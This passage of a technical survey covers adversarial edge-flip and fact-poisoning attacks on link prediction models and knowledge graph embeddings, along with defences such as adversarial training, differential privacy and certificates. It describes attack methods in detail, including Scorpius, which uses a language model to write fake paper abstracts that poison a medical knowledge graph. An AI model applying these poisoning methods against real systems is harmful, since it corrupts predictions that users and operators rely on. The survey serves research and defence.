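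The attack on SEAL had a 100% success rate, so it hid every true link, 10 in each of the five runs. The gap therefore can't be due to the non-links that made up half of SEAL's targets, even though non-links are usually easier to reverse. The attackers' methods are a more likely cause. Lin and colleagues ran SEAL on each candidate flip and kept the most damaging one. Chen, Shi and colleagues used gradients, which only estimate the damage, so a full search might have fooled the auto-encoder more often. The cut-offs are unlikely to be the cause, because SEAL's training on equal numbers of links and non-links sets about the same low threshold for predicting a link as the auto-encoder's weighting.

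Gupta and Chakraborty tested both families under the same attack budget. They deleted 1,000 links from each citation network, retrained every method, and measured how well it predicted links and sorted papers into topics. The table gives average precision for link prediction. For topics it gives micro F1, which here equals the share of papers sorted correctly.

| Method | Cora, links | Cora, topics | Citeseer, links | Citeseer, topics |
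|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk | 0.95 → 0.91 | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.95 → 0.81 | 0.66 → 0.56 |
| node2vec | 0.95 → 0.90 | 0.79 → 0.71 | 0.92 → 0.76 | 0.65 → 0.56 |
| LINE | 0.95 → 0.90 | 0.74 → 0.69 | 0.95 → 0.79 | 0.59 → 0.50 |
| Graph convolutional network | 0.59 → 0.49 | 0.78 → 0.74 | 0.40 → 0.08 | 0.63 → 0.55 |

The graph convolutional network, which uses the standard layer, lost about twice as much precision on links as the embeddings did. But Gupta and Chakraborty had trained it to predict topics, which rewards placing papers on the same topic together whether or not one cites the other, and it was already a poor link predictor before the attack. On topic prediction, it lost slightly less than most of the embeddings did.

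No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested both embeddings and graph neural networks built for link prediction against edge flips with equal budgets. Li and colleagues compared several attacks on only one kind of model. Pu and colleagues tested their altered networks on DeepWalk, node2vec and graph neural networks, but they changed link weights instead of flipping links.

The evidence suggests only that the graph auto-encoder resists flips designed for other models, and that it resists simple rules such as DICE, at least when the attacker wants to hide a link. SEAL, another graph neural network, can be as easy to fool as a similarity score when the attacker can query it freely.

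### Link prediction beside node classification

Most research on attacking graph models concerns node classification, and its results may not carry over to link prediction. Mara and colleagues concluded that attacks harmed node classification more than network reconstruction, their test of recovering the original links from an attacked network. On the Facebook graph, most methods kept an AUC close to 1 over a wide range of random attacks.

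Mara and colleagues find this notable because, in reconstruction, the attack both distorts the vectors and gives the classifier wrong examples of which pairs are linked, but in node classification the labels stay correct.

The two tasks used different networks, however. In the classification networks, Citeseer and Cora, papers have about four links each. The political blogs in the reconstruction test have 27 and the Facebook users have 44, so one flip matters much less to each node. Reconstruction is also easier than finding hidden links, because if an attacker deletes 20% of the links, the embedding still trains on the other 80%, which make up most of what it has to recover. Mara and colleagues used only simple rules to choose the flips and did not test any graph neural networks.

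Gupta and Chakraborty give a fairer comparison, because they used the same networks and the same method of choosing deletions for both tasks. On Cora, the three embeddings lost 0.04 to 0.05 in average precision on links and 0.05 to 0.08 in the share of correct topics. On Citeseer, where 1,000 deletions remove about 27% of the links, they lost 0.14 to 0.16 on links and about 0.09 to 0.10 on topics. The two measures are on different scales, so small differences mean little, but these figures don't suggest that link prediction is the safer task.

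Bojchevski and Günnemann tested whether link deletions designed to attack DeepWalk also work against other methods in node classification. The table shows the percentage change in the F1 score. Label propagation learns no vectors and instead spreads the known labels along the links.

| Links deleted | DeepWalk | node2vec | Spectral embedding | Label propagation | Graph convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
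| Cora, 250 | −3.97 | −2.04 | −2.11 | −5.78 | −3.34 |
| Cora, 500 | −4.71 | −3.48 | −4.57 | −8.95 | −2.33 |
| Citeseer, 250 | −5.73 | −6.45 | −3.58 | −4.99 | −2.21 |
| Citeseer, 500 | −11.47 | −10.24 | −4.57 | −6.27 | −8.61 |

The graph convolutional network lost less performance than DeepWalk in every row, but the flips were designed for DeepWalk. Its results are also erratic. On Cora, it lost less from 500 deletions than from 250. When a simple centrality rule chose the deletions, it lost 6.33% from 250 and 0.64% from 500. Differences of two or three points in its column could easily be noise.

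Link flips designed to fool a graph neural network can hurt DeepWalk even more. When Zügner and Günnemann changed 5% of the links in the political blogs network, the error rate rose from 6% to 23% for the graph convolutional network and from 5% to 59% for DeepWalk. On Citeseer, however, DeepWalk's error rate did not rise.

Differences in attack budgets can greatly exaggerate how fragile node classification is relative to link prediction. Bojchevski and Günnemann's targeted attacks caused an average of 78% of Cora's nodes to be misclassified, against 34% for random flips, but their link attack lowered average precision by only about 10%. The node attacks had a separate budget for each node, equal to its number of links plus three, while the link attack spread about 1,000 flips over some 3,200 pairs. When Chen, Shi and colleagues gave each target pair its own budget, their flips hid 77% to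 100% of the links from DeepWalk.

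## What happens when one fact is changed in a knowledge graph?

The networks in the attacks so far have one kind of link. A knowledge graph has many kinds, because each link is a fact that joins two entities by a named relation, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). Researchers call this a triple and its parts the subject, the relation and the object. The order matters because swapping the subject and object can make a fact false. Most knowledge graphs are missing many facts. Méroué and colleagues cite a 2015 finding that 58% of the scientists in DBpedia, a graph built from Wikipedia, had no link to their field.

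A knowledge graph embedding learns a vector for every entity and usually for every relation, and a formula turns the three vectors of a possible fact into a score. Adding or deleting one fact is a poisoning attack because it changes the vectors when the operator retrains the model. Most studies allow one change per target fact, a far smaller limit than the total degree of the target's two entities.

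### How DistMult scores a fact

DistMult, a model from 2015, multiplies the three vectors entry by entry and adds up the products:

score(s, r, o) = Σᵢ sᵢ rᵢ oᵢ

Suppose Marie Curie's vector is (1, 2, 0.5), the vector for "born in" is (2, 1, −1) and Warsaw's is (1.5, 0.5, 1). Multiplying the three vectors entry by entry gives 3, 1 and −0.5, which add up to a score of 3.5. The sigmoid function turns this score into a probability of 97%. If the vector for Paris is (0.5, −1, 1), "born in Paris" scores −1.5, which gives a probability of 18%.

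The order of multiplication doesn't change the result, so DistMult also gives 3.5 to (Warsaw, born in, Marie Curie). This flaw matters a lot for attacks. The same studies also include three other models. ComplEx uses complex numbers, so the two directions can have different scores. TransE treats a relation as a shift that should move the subject's vector to the object's. ConvE passes the subject and relation through a small neural network and compares the output with the object.

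### Ranks instead of a cut-off

Researchers rarely ask these models a yes-or-no question. They ask where Marie Curie was born, score every entity as a possible answer, and look at the position of the right one:

rank = 1 + number of other entities with a higher score

The count leaves out other entities that would also make a true fact already in the data, so a model is not penalized for ranking another correct answer higher. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR), already used for temporal networks, is the average of 1/rank over the questions. Hits@1 is the share of questions for which the model ranks the right answer first.

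Because mean reciprocal rank (MRR) depends only on where the true answer ranks, an attacker can lower it without pushing a probability below 0.5, and can do so by raising a rival answer instead of lowering the true one. MRR also gives heavy weight to the top of the list. Falling from first place to second lowers a fact's reciprocal rank by 0.5, while falling from second to thousandth lowers it by slightly less. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two facts that both rank second. If one edit moves both to third place, the MRR falls from 0.5 to 0.33. If another edit moves only one of them, to fourth, the MRR falls to 0.38, although the total number of places lost is the same.

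### CRIAGE

*Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications* (Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh, 2019) introduces CRIAGE, a method that searches for the single fact whose addition or removal would most change a target fact's score after retraining. For a target (s, r, o), CRIAGE considers only facts (s′, r′, o) with the same object. It assumes that only the object's vector changes, much as the CNE gradient allows only one node's vector to change.

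Let z be the entry-by-entry product of the vectors for s and r, and z′ the same product for s′ and r′. Let φ be the model's probability for the new fact and H the Hessian of the training loss with respect to o. Adding the fact changes the target's score by about

(1 − φ) z · (H + φ(1 − φ) z′z′ᵀ)⁻¹ z′

This formula is again force divided by stiffness. The new fact pulls o towards z′, and the pull is stronger the lower the probability the model gave that fact. The bracket is the stiffness o already had plus the stiffness the new fact adds. Chen and colleagues' formula for CNE leaves out the added stiffness, which is why it overshot when a link was added in the line example.

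In the Warsaw example, suppose an attacker adds the false fact (Pierre Curie, married to, Warsaw), with z′ = (−1, −1, 0), to which DistMult gives a probability of 12%. If Warsaw's stiffness is 2 in every direction, its vector moves to about (1.10, 0.10, 1). The score of "Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw" drops from 3.5 to 1.9, which still gives a probability of 87%. But if Kraków scores 2.5, it now ranks first, and the reciprocal rank halves. The example uses an implausible fact because Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that CRIAGE's attacks mostly aim to change the object's apparent type, for example by making a city look like a person.

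The formula for deletions is the same expression with a minus sign in front. Strictly, the deleted fact's stiffness should be subtracted inside the bracket, not added, so the formula will underestimate the effect of deletions, especially for entities with few facts.

CRIAGE's estimate of the effect of changing one fact was tested on two small graphs, Nations and Kinship, by changing one fact at a time, retraining, and comparing the true ranking of the effects with the estimated one. For ten random targets, the rank correlation was 0.94 to 0.95 on Nations and 0.99 on Kinship. Influence functions that use the Hessian of all the parameters reached 0.99 on both, but ran out of memory when the vectors had more than about ten dimensions. Without any Hessian, the correlation on Nations was only 0.12 to 0.15. These are good results for CRIAGE, but the graphs are easy tests. Nations, for example,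 has 1,592 training facts about 14 entities, so changing one fact hardly alters the Hessian for any entity's vector.

Finding a fact to add is harder than finding one to delete, because a target has few neighbours but many possible additions. YAGO3-10, a graph of 123,170 entities and 37 relations, has about 4.5 million candidates for each target. Rather than search them all, CRIAGE treats z′, the vector representing the new fact's subject and relation, as a free variable and follows the gradient to the value that would change the score the most. A second network, trained to invert the embedding, then decodes that vector into a subject and a relation. It recovered both correctly for 89.5% to 98% of known pairs. The ideal vector may not match any real pair, so decoding may lose some of the effect.

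On YAGO3-10, one fact chosen this way per test fact lowered DistMult's Hits@1 from 37% to 29.1%, compared with 34.9% for random false facts. A version that could also raise the runner-up lowered it to 26.9%. The paper's introduction reports larger drops, 50.7 points on YAGO3-10 and 27.3 on WN18 (a graph of word meanings), but these come from the 100 test facts per graph that DistMult had got right by the narrowest margins. Random false facts caused drops of 12.4 and 9.6 points on the same sets.

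CRIAGE performed worse in later tests. When Lonardi and colleagues deleted the facts it picked for 50 top-ranked ComplEx predictions, 96% of the predictions still ranked first.

### Tracing a prediction to the facts behind it

*Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) uses existing methods that explain a model's output by finding the training examples most responsible for it. The attacker knows the learned vectors and may change one fact that shares an entity with the target.

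The attacker can score each candidate fact in three ways. The simplest compares the products that DistMult adds up for each fact, which are (3, 1, −0.5) for Marie Curie and Warsaw. The second compares gradients, the directions in which two facts push the model's parameters during training. The third, the influence function, takes the most computation. To delete a fact, the attacker removes the one with the highest score. To add a fact, the attacker copies the highest-scoring one and replaces one of its entities with the least similar entity in the graph.

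The targets were 100 test facts that the original model ranked first, so the MRR started at 1. The table shows the MRR after deletions and retraining on two graphs, WN18RR (a harder version of WN18) and FB15k-237 (general facts from Freebase).

| Fact deleted | WN18RR: DistMult | ConvE | TransE | FB15k-237: DistMult | ConvE | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, anywhere | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
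| Random, near the target | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| CRIAGE | 0.73 | failed | – | 0.62 | failed | – |
| Most similar fact (cosine) | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Most similar gradient (cosine) | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Influence function | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

On WN18RR, deleting one well-chosen fact per target ruined most of DistMult's predictions. The influence function did no better than the comparisons that take less computation, except that comparing the facts themselves failed on ConvE, probably because ConvE's predictions depend heavily on its layers.

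Deleting random facts from a graph of 310,116 should barely affect 100 particular predictions, yet DistMult's MRR on FB15k-237 fell to 0.68 (top row). Most of that fall must come from retraining and from the choice of targets. Bhardwaj and colleagues picked facts that one training run had ranked first, and another run will rank some of them lower. Méroué and colleagues found that for most models and datasets, two runs with different random seeds agreed on the top answer to at most about 60% of questions, though overall MRR hardly changed.

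On FB15k-237, noise accounts for the drop in DistMult's MRR from 1 to 0.68, and the best attack accounts for the further drop to 0.56. On WN18RR, the attack accounts for nearly all of the damage. The size of the noise also varies between laboratories. With ComplEx on FB15k-237, random deletions left only 51% of targets in first place in Bhardwaj and colleagues' test, but CRIAGE's deletions left 96% in first place in Lonardi and colleagues' test. The two teams may have retrained or ranked differently, so their MRR figures shouldn't be combined in one table.

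Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute WN18RR's fragility to its sparsity. It has about 2.3 facts per entity, compared with 21 in FB15k-237, so each prediction rests on fewer facts. This agrees with results from plain networks, where nodes with few links were the easiest to move.

### What relation types change

Sparsity probably isn't the whole explanation. Many relations in WN18RR hold in both directions, such as "derivationally related form", which links words like "feverish" and "pyrexia". If the training graph contains (pyrexia, related form, feverish) and the target is (feverish, related form, pyrexia), DistMult always gives the two facts the same score, so training on one has the same effect as training on the other. Their product vectors are also identical, so the similarity attack will rank the reversed fact first. Deleting it is close to deleting the target link itself, which the attacks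 on plain networks do not allow.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMAtKGE*, found this same example with a language model. They gave it the target and a short list of nearby facts as a multiple-choice question, and it chose the reversed fact because the two "reinforce each other". The attacker never sees the embedding. On WN18RR the method lowered DistMult's MRR to 0.21 and ConvE's to 0.14, compared with 0.88 and 0.86 after random deletions. On FB15k-237 it did hardly better than random deletion against DistMult, with an MRR of 0.65 compared with 0.66.

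The explanations for each choice read well but aren't always sound. In the fever example, the language model correctly read (hyperpyrexia, hypernym, pyrexia) as "hyperpyrexia is a type of pyrexia", then read (pyrexia, hypernym, symptom) backwards and called it an error. When Li, Yao and colleagues reran the influence-function attack on ConvE, it left an MRR of 0.86 on WN18RR, compared with 0.22 for Bhardwaj and colleagues. Li, Yao and colleagues targeted only facts that all four models ranked first, but a gap that large suggests that the attack depends heavily on its implementation.

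An attacker who adds facts can also exploit relation types. *Pattern Over-Generalization of Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2026) defines a pattern as a rule that if certain facts are in the graph, another fact is too. In *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) used such patterns to promote decoys, which are false answers that compete with the true one. To damage the prediction (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw), an attacker could add (Paris, born in, Marie Curie). In DistMult, this raises the score of the decoy (Marie Curie, born in, Paris) by exactly as much as the score of the added fact. Attacks based on symmetry, like this one, worked across all four models and both graphs they tested.

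Shared relation vectors also make influence less local. Every "born in" fact in the graph helps train the vector for that relation, so two facts can affect each other even if no path connects them. Lonardi and colleagues point out that an attacker can safely ignore disconnected parts of the graph only if the relation vectors stay fixed or the parts share no parameters. One fact among thousands will rarely change a common relation's vector much, and in practice methods still assume that influence is local. *Efficient Knowledge Graph Unlearning with Zeroth-order Information*, a 2025 paper on making a model forget facts, uses influence functions to estimate the effect of a deletion and proposes updating only the vectors within a few links of it.

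### Adding facts

Adding a single fact did much less damage than deleting one. In the instance-attribution tests, the best addition lowered DistMult's MRR only to 0.89 on WN18RR and to 0.61 on FB15k-237, where random additions near the target lowered it to 0.65. Against TransE on WN18RR, no chosen addition lowered MRR more than a random one nearby. For DeepWalk, however, Sun and colleagues found that a few additions did more harm than many deletions. Their attacker could add hundreds of links anywhere, while here one false fact has to outweigh all the remaining true ones.

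Raising the predicted probability of a false fact is easier, because there is less existing evidence to outweigh. In 2024, Yang, Xu and colleagues built a graph of drugs, diseases and genes from 3.8 million medical papers and tried to make a chosen drug look relevant to a chosen disease (*Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*). Adding one link between the two raised the share of chosen drugs ranked first for their disease from 0.3% to 48.2%, and the share in the top ten from 1.9% to 64.3%. The DistMult and ComplEx models were more sensitive than ConvE, which shares most of its parameters across the graph.

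That link is the fact the attacker wants predicted, so it is a crude test and easy to spot. The full method, Scorpius, looks for a less conspicuous link and never edits the graph directly. A language model writes the abstract of a fake paper, and the software that builds the graph processes it along with the real ones. One abstract moved 71.3% of drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 into the top ten. Rare and new drugs were the easiest to promote, as one would expect if their vectors depend on only a few links.

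## What limits an attacker, and what protects a link predictor?

Most of the attacks so far assume that the attacker sees the whole network, knows the model or can train a copy of it, and can flip any edge. Someone running fake accounts on a social network has few of these advantages. They control a handful of accounts, see only what the site shows, and must avoid being caught before the operator next trains the model.

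### Networks that keep changing

In a network that changes over time, the attacker also has to decide when to make each flip. In *Time-aware Gradient Attack on Dynamic Network Link Prediction*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) attacked DDNE, a neural network that reads a node's links in successive snapshots of a network and predicts its links in the next one. The attacker knows every detail of the model and may make ten flips, all to the target node's links.

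At each step, the attacker differentiates the target link's predicted probability with respect to the node's links in every snapshot and shortlists the flips with the largest gradients. Because gradients can be misleading, the attacker runs DDNE with each shortlisted flip and keeps the one that lowers the probability most, then recalculates the gradients.

The table shows how often this hid a link in four email networks, with the average number of flips in brackets. A failed attack counts as ten flips. Each figure covers 100 links.

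| Emails among | Links DDNE was surest of | Links between the busiest nodes | Links on the most shortest paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of a manufacturing company | 100% (2.7) | 99% (1.7) | 100% (1.5) |
| Democratic National Committee | 93% (5.4) | 90% (4.5) | 95% (4.3) |
| Linux kernel developers | 73% (5.7) | 38% (7.8) | 77% (3.8) |
| Enron staff | 83% (4.2) | 86% (6.0) | 98% (2.2) |

In the Democratic National Committee network, ten random flips of the target node's links hid none of the links that DDNE predicted with the highest confidence. A rule based on common neighbours hid 40% of them, and a gradient attack that did not compare snapshots hid 54%. The attack was usually weaker when DDNE used four snapshots instead of two, so a longer history offers some protection.

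Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who could only add links. The attack's success rate fell from 83% to 69% on the Enron links to which DDNE gave the highest probabilities, and from 86% to 20% on links between Enron's most connected nodes.

The attack also edits past snapshots of the network. A slower version that searched more combinations tended to change the older snapshots, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues consider those changes harder to notice. Unless attackers can alter the stored records, they have to create the misleading links in advance and hope that later interactions don't weaken their influence.

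The same problem affects the paper's most practical example, a network of 2,866 addresses on the Ethereum blockchain. The attack hid 81% of the target transactions with an average of 5.6 flips. A blockchain is a permanent record, so a user could add transfers but not delete them. Most links in this network join ordinary accounts to mining pools. The paper gives no separate success rate for transfers between ordinary accounts, the ones an investigator would care about most.

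### Attacking without seeing the model

An attacker can query a model for predictions without knowing its parameters or design. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Black-Box Evasion Attacks to Link Prediction in Dynamic Graphs*, trained such an attacker by trial and error against DyGCN, which combines a graph neural network with a network that tracks changes over time.

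Each step deletes a link between two popular nodes and adds one between two obscure nodes, so the number of links stays the same. If the step causes more wrong predictions, the attacker receives a reward equal to the drop in the F1 score. Otherwise, it receives a penalty. F1 combines the share of predicted links that are real with the share of real links that the model predicted. The attacker could change up to 2% of the links in each of the ten snapshots that DyGCN takes as input.

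| F1 score | People's contacts, by wireless device | Conference attendees | Voles caught in the same traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.950 | 0.558 | 0.650 |
| Random flips anywhere | 0.947 | 0.553 | 0.551 |
| Random flips among the same popular and obscure nodes | 0.935 | 0.536 | 0.502 |
| Trained attacker | 0.832 | 0.465 | 0.354 |

The trained attacker did the most damage on all three networks, but the test used only five sequences of snapshots per network, and neighbouring sequences share nine of their ten input snapshots.

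Calculating the reward requires the true future links, so Fan and colleagues sensibly trained the attacker on earlier periods, whose outcomes are known, and tested it on later ones.

The number of queries is a bigger obstacle. According to *Practicable Black-box Evasion Attacks on Link Prediction in Dynamic Graphs*, this attack needs millions. Limited to about 5,000 queries, it did worse than random flips in six of nine combinations of model and network. The attack's summary of the network's state depends on how many links each node has, which hardly changes from one flip to the next, so it got stuck repeating the same useless action.

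The paper's own attack summarizes the whole sequence of snapshots and shares experience between several targets. It beat random flips in all nine combinations, by 0.003 to 0.086 in F1. However, it learned from the true links of the period it was attacking, which a real attacker would not have.

### Few accounts, little attention, and no live tests

The attack on SEAL was weaker but still worked when the attacker controlled only a quarter of the nodes. However, someone with a few fake accounts would control far less than a quarter of a social network.

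Studies model an attacker's need to avoid detection with simple rules, such as capping the number of flips, keeping the number of links constant or leaving the degree distribution nearly unchanged. These rules are easy to program, but they don't show whether a site's fraud team would notice fifty new friendships on an account that normally adds two a year.

All the evidence in this section comes from experiments on recorded networks, and none of these studies changed links on a working recommendation service and measured what its users saw. Fake followers and link farms show that people manipulate links for gain, but they don't show that a computed edge flip would work against a live system, which may also use purchases, text and location.

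### Checking the most sensitive pairs

Chen and colleagues, who ranked flips by sensitivity in CNE, suggest that operators could protect the pairs at the top of the ranking, but they did not test this. An operator might ask both people to confirm a friendship, or leave a new link out of training until another source supports it.

Scoring flips takes little computation, but checking the flagged links could take a lot of work. In the political books network, the top 15 flips had nearly equal scores, so no short list would cover most of the danger. Many of the flagged links would be real friendships between people in different camps. The ranking could also miss a flip aimed at a particular pair of nodes.

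An operator who uses the closed form should also score new links before they enter the training data. In the example with five nodes on a line, the closed form gives the new link from i to the node at +2 a score of 0.82. After the model is retrained with that link, the closed form scores its removal at only 0.13, because i has moved towards its new neighbour and is harder to shift. Retraining gives about 0.34 for the addition and 0.31 for the removal.

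### Cleaning the graph

Many defences for graph neural networks try to remove or discount suspicious links. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes defences that learn a corrected graph together with the model, and others that give less weight to links between dissimilar nodes, where attacks concentrate. *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (2025) proposes scoring the links and pruning the fragile ones, but warns that this can remove structure the model needs.

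This is a particular problem for link prediction, because a predictor also has to learn genuine links between dissimilar nodes. *Combating Bilateral Edge Noise for Robust Link Prediction* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compares several methods, including one that prunes links between dissimilar nodes. On the unaltered Cora network, pruning lowered a graph neural network's AUC from 0.869 to 0.841. When false links equal to 20% of the real ones were added, the AUC was 0.814 with pruning and 0.811 without.

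### Adversarial training

Adversarial training exposes a model to harmful changes while it learns. Dai, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Network Embedding*, adapted it to DeepWalk by changing the vectors instead of the links. For each batch of nodes, the method finds the small shift that would raise the training loss fastest:

n = ε g / ‖g‖

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a node's vector and ε sets the size of the shift. Training then lowers the loss at both the original and the shifted vectors. Closely connected pairs get smaller shifts, so that the method doesn't push them apart.

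The AUC for link prediction rose from 0.609 to 0.644 on Cora and from 0.609 to 0.656 on Citeseer. The average gain over five networks was 4.6%, while random shifts produced almost no gain. The method needs an extra gradient calculation for each batch, and the best ε varied between networks from 0.5 to 1.1. Much larger values of ε made the predictions sharply worse.

All of these results come from unaltered networks, so they show better predictions but don't measure resistance to edge flips. A follow-up, *Understanding and Improvement of Adversarial Training for Network Embedding* (2021), notes that the method perturbs the model's parameters rather than its input. It is unclear whether this would help against a flip. A loss that changes little when a vector shifts also resists the shift less, so the same flip could move the vector farther, even if each unit of movement then had less effect.

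*AdvSynGNN* (2026) reports the highest AUC among the methods it compares on four networks and attributes this result to adversarial perturbations. That comparison, too, measures how well the model recovers links, not how well it withstands flips chosen by an attacker.

### Training that expects false links

Zhou and colleagues tested altered networks. They point out that false links can do harm in two places, because operators usually split the known links at random into an input graph and a set of training labels, and false links end up in both. The model's representations of different node pairs then become hard to tell apart.

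Two proposed remedies are RGIB-SSL and RGIB-REP. RGIB-SSL makes two randomly altered copies of the graph at each training step and trains the model to represent each pair of nodes similarly in both copies, while keeping the representations of different pairs spread out. RGIB-REP estimates how reliable each link is and trains on a sample of the more reliable ones.

The table gives the AUC when false links appear only in the graph. The chosen links come from Nettack, Zügner and colleagues' attack on node classifiers.

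| Network and false links added | Standard training, random links | Standard training, chosen links | RGIB-SSL, chosen links | RGIB-REP, chosen links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, none | 0.869 | 0.869 | 0.926 | 0.876 |
| Cora, 20% | 0.803 | 0.797 | 0.830 | 0.841 |
| Cora, 60% | 0.749 | 0.701 | 0.805 | 0.761 |
| Citeseer, none | 0.832 | 0.832 | 0.915 | 0.842 |
| Citeseer, 20% | 0.805 | 0.814 | 0.866 | 0.838 |
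| Citeseer, 60% | 0.758 | 0.748 | 0.802 | 0.789 |

Both methods beat standard training in every row, but part of RGIB-SSL's lead comes from better predictions on the clean network. With 20% chosen links on Cora, RGIB-SSL lost 0.096 in AUC, compared with 0.072 for standard training and 0.035 for RGIB-REP. With 60%, RGIB-SSL lost less than standard training.

The attack was also mild. On Citeseer, 20% of chosen links did less harm than 20% of random ones, probably because Nettack aims at node labels, although Zhou and colleagues describe chosen links as more harmful. Sun and colleagues did far more damage to DeepWalk on Cora, with fewer added links, by aiming at the test pairs. A defence against edge flips needs to be tested against attacks aimed at the test pairs.

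The methods also have drawbacks. Both have several settings that strongly affect the results. RGIB-SSL processes two graphs at every step, and on the dense Facebook network it slightly lowered the AUC on clean data, from 0.987 to 0.985.

### Limiting what one edge can do

The defences above have been judged by experiment, and a better attack could overturn the results. Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit instead. Epasto, Mirrokni and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Graph Learning via Sensitivity-Bounded Personalized PageRank*, use the edge-level version. A randomized method A satisfies it if, for any two graphs G and G′ that differ in one edge, and any set S of possible outputs,

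Pr[A(G) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(G′) ∈ S]

(This ε is unrelated to the one in adversarial training.) With ε = 0.1, flipping an edge can make any output at most 1.11 times as likely, and with ε = 1 at most 2.7 times. The inequality is meant to protect privacy, since someone who sees the output learns little about whether a particular link exists. It also limits an attacker, because G and G′ differ by one edge flip.

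Personalized PageRank describes a node by where random walks from it tend to be when each step has a fixed chance α of jumping back to the start. It can be computed by placing one unit of flow at the source node. Each node then keeps a share α of the flow it receives and passes part of the rest to its neighbours. A node with few links sends a large share of its outgoing flow along each one, so adding a link can redirect much of that flow.

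If every node has at least D links and one of the source's own links is flipped, the absolute changes in the vector's entries add up to at most 2(1 − α)/(αD). For a flip elsewhere, the bound is D times smaller. With α = 0.08, as in the experiments, and D = 50, the two bounds are 0.46 and 0.009. In the karate club, member 12 has only one friend, so D = 1 and both bounds are 23. They are uninformative there because the total change can never exceed 2.

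Epasto and colleagues therefore cap the total flow each node may pass on, at a fixed amount per link. The cap guarantees that changing one edge in any graph changes the vector by at most a chosen σ. Adding random noise of scale σ/ε to every entry then makes the method differentially private. A smaller σ needs less noise, but the cap then distorts the vector more, especially around nodes with few links.

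### What the limit means for a predicted link

Anything computed only from the noisy vectors keeps the privacy guarantee. *PriDyG* (2026) relies on this to predict links from the cosine similarity of vectors that are already private. A classifier trained on known links, as is common with DeepWalk, would use the protected links again, so it would need its own protection.

Suppose a private predictor, which adds fresh noise on each run, predicts a link between two nodes in 60% of runs. One flip can move that share only to between 56% and 64% if ε = 0.1, but to between 22% and 85% if ε = 1. The ε values add up over multiple flips, so ten flips at ε = 0.1 have the same bound as one flip at ε = 1. If a score combines two nodes' separately computed vectors, the ε values of the two vectors also add up.

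The guarantee covers the distribution of the outputs, so it doesn't ensure that a predicted probability is correct or close to what the model would have given without noise. The version that Epasto and colleagues tested lets each user's results depend freely on that user's own links and protects only other users' links, so it doesn't limit the effect of direct flips at the source node. They tested it on node ranking and classification, not link prediction.

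Protecting privacy can distort a network heavily. The simplest private method, which Epasto and colleagues used as a baseline, randomly changes entries of the adjacency matrix. With ε = 1, applying it to every pair in the karate club would delete about 21 of the 78 friendships and add about 130 false ones.

More refined methods also perform poorly when ε is small. In *PrivDPR* (2025), four private methods had AUCs of 0.49 to 0.51 on Cora with ε = 0.1, which is no better than guessing. Such a predictor is hard to manipulate only because its predictions contain almost no information about the links.

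Part of the conflict is unavoidable because link prediction is meant to reveal the links that edge-level privacy is meant to hide. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for releasing private graphs, gives an upper limit of 50% plus (e^ε − 1)/2 on the accuracy of predicting the protected links, which is about 55% at ε = 0.1. In its experiments, accuracy stayed around 60% at every privacy level, which the review attributes to links depending on one another. The noise hides the effect of one edge, but the surrounding links can still reveal whether that edge exists.

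### Certificates

A robustness certificate is a proof that no attack within a given budget can change a particular prediction. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (2019) gave the first such certificate for graph neural networks against changes to links. A later approach trains many models on separate parts of the data and takes the majority answer. In *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025), the certified number of changes is half the winning margin. If 60 models predict one answer and 39 predict another, ten changes can't reverse the result. Both papers certify classifications, not predicted links.

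Edge-level differential privacy can certify link predictions against edge flips. If a predictor gives the same yes-or-no answer in 90% of its runs with ε = 0.1, the privacy guarantee ensures that this remains the majority answer after any 16 flips. With ε = 1, the guarantee covers only one flip. It is hard to build a predictor that is this consistent at ε = 0.1 and still useful.

Certificates designed for link prediction seem to exist only for knowledge graphs. *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (2025) certifies how far the numerical input to a query can shift without changing the answer. This doesn't cover edge flips, because it doesn't show how far the vectors would move if the model were retrained after a fact was added or deleted.

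*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) counts changed facts directly. It draws random subgraphs that keep each fact with probability p, and takes a majority vote over the answers they give. If a share v of the votes goes to the winner, the certified number of changes is

ln[v/(1 − v)] / (2 |ln(1 − p)|)

With 90% of the votes, the guarantee covers one fact if p = 0.5 and ten if p = 0.1. Keeping fewer facts makes the guarantee stronger, but each vote then uses less information.

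The formula seems to overstate the protection. With p = 0.5, a false fact added by an attacker appears in half the subgraphs. If the model changes its answer whenever that fact is present, the winning answer's share falls from 90% to 45%, so one added fact is enough to lose the majority. By the same reasoning, p = 0.1 protects against five added facts, not the ten the formula gives. The larger figures could hold only if something about these models prevents them from changing their answers this way.

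Other bounds describe the average case. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculate how much an edge change alters a trained network's vectors on average across possible node features. They argue that worst-case bounds can be too pessimistic for ordinary data. An operator could use this average to judge the effect of accidental errors, but an attacker chooses which edges to flip. Zhang and colleagues also used the formula to build an attack, which on average moved the vectors farther than earlier methods did.
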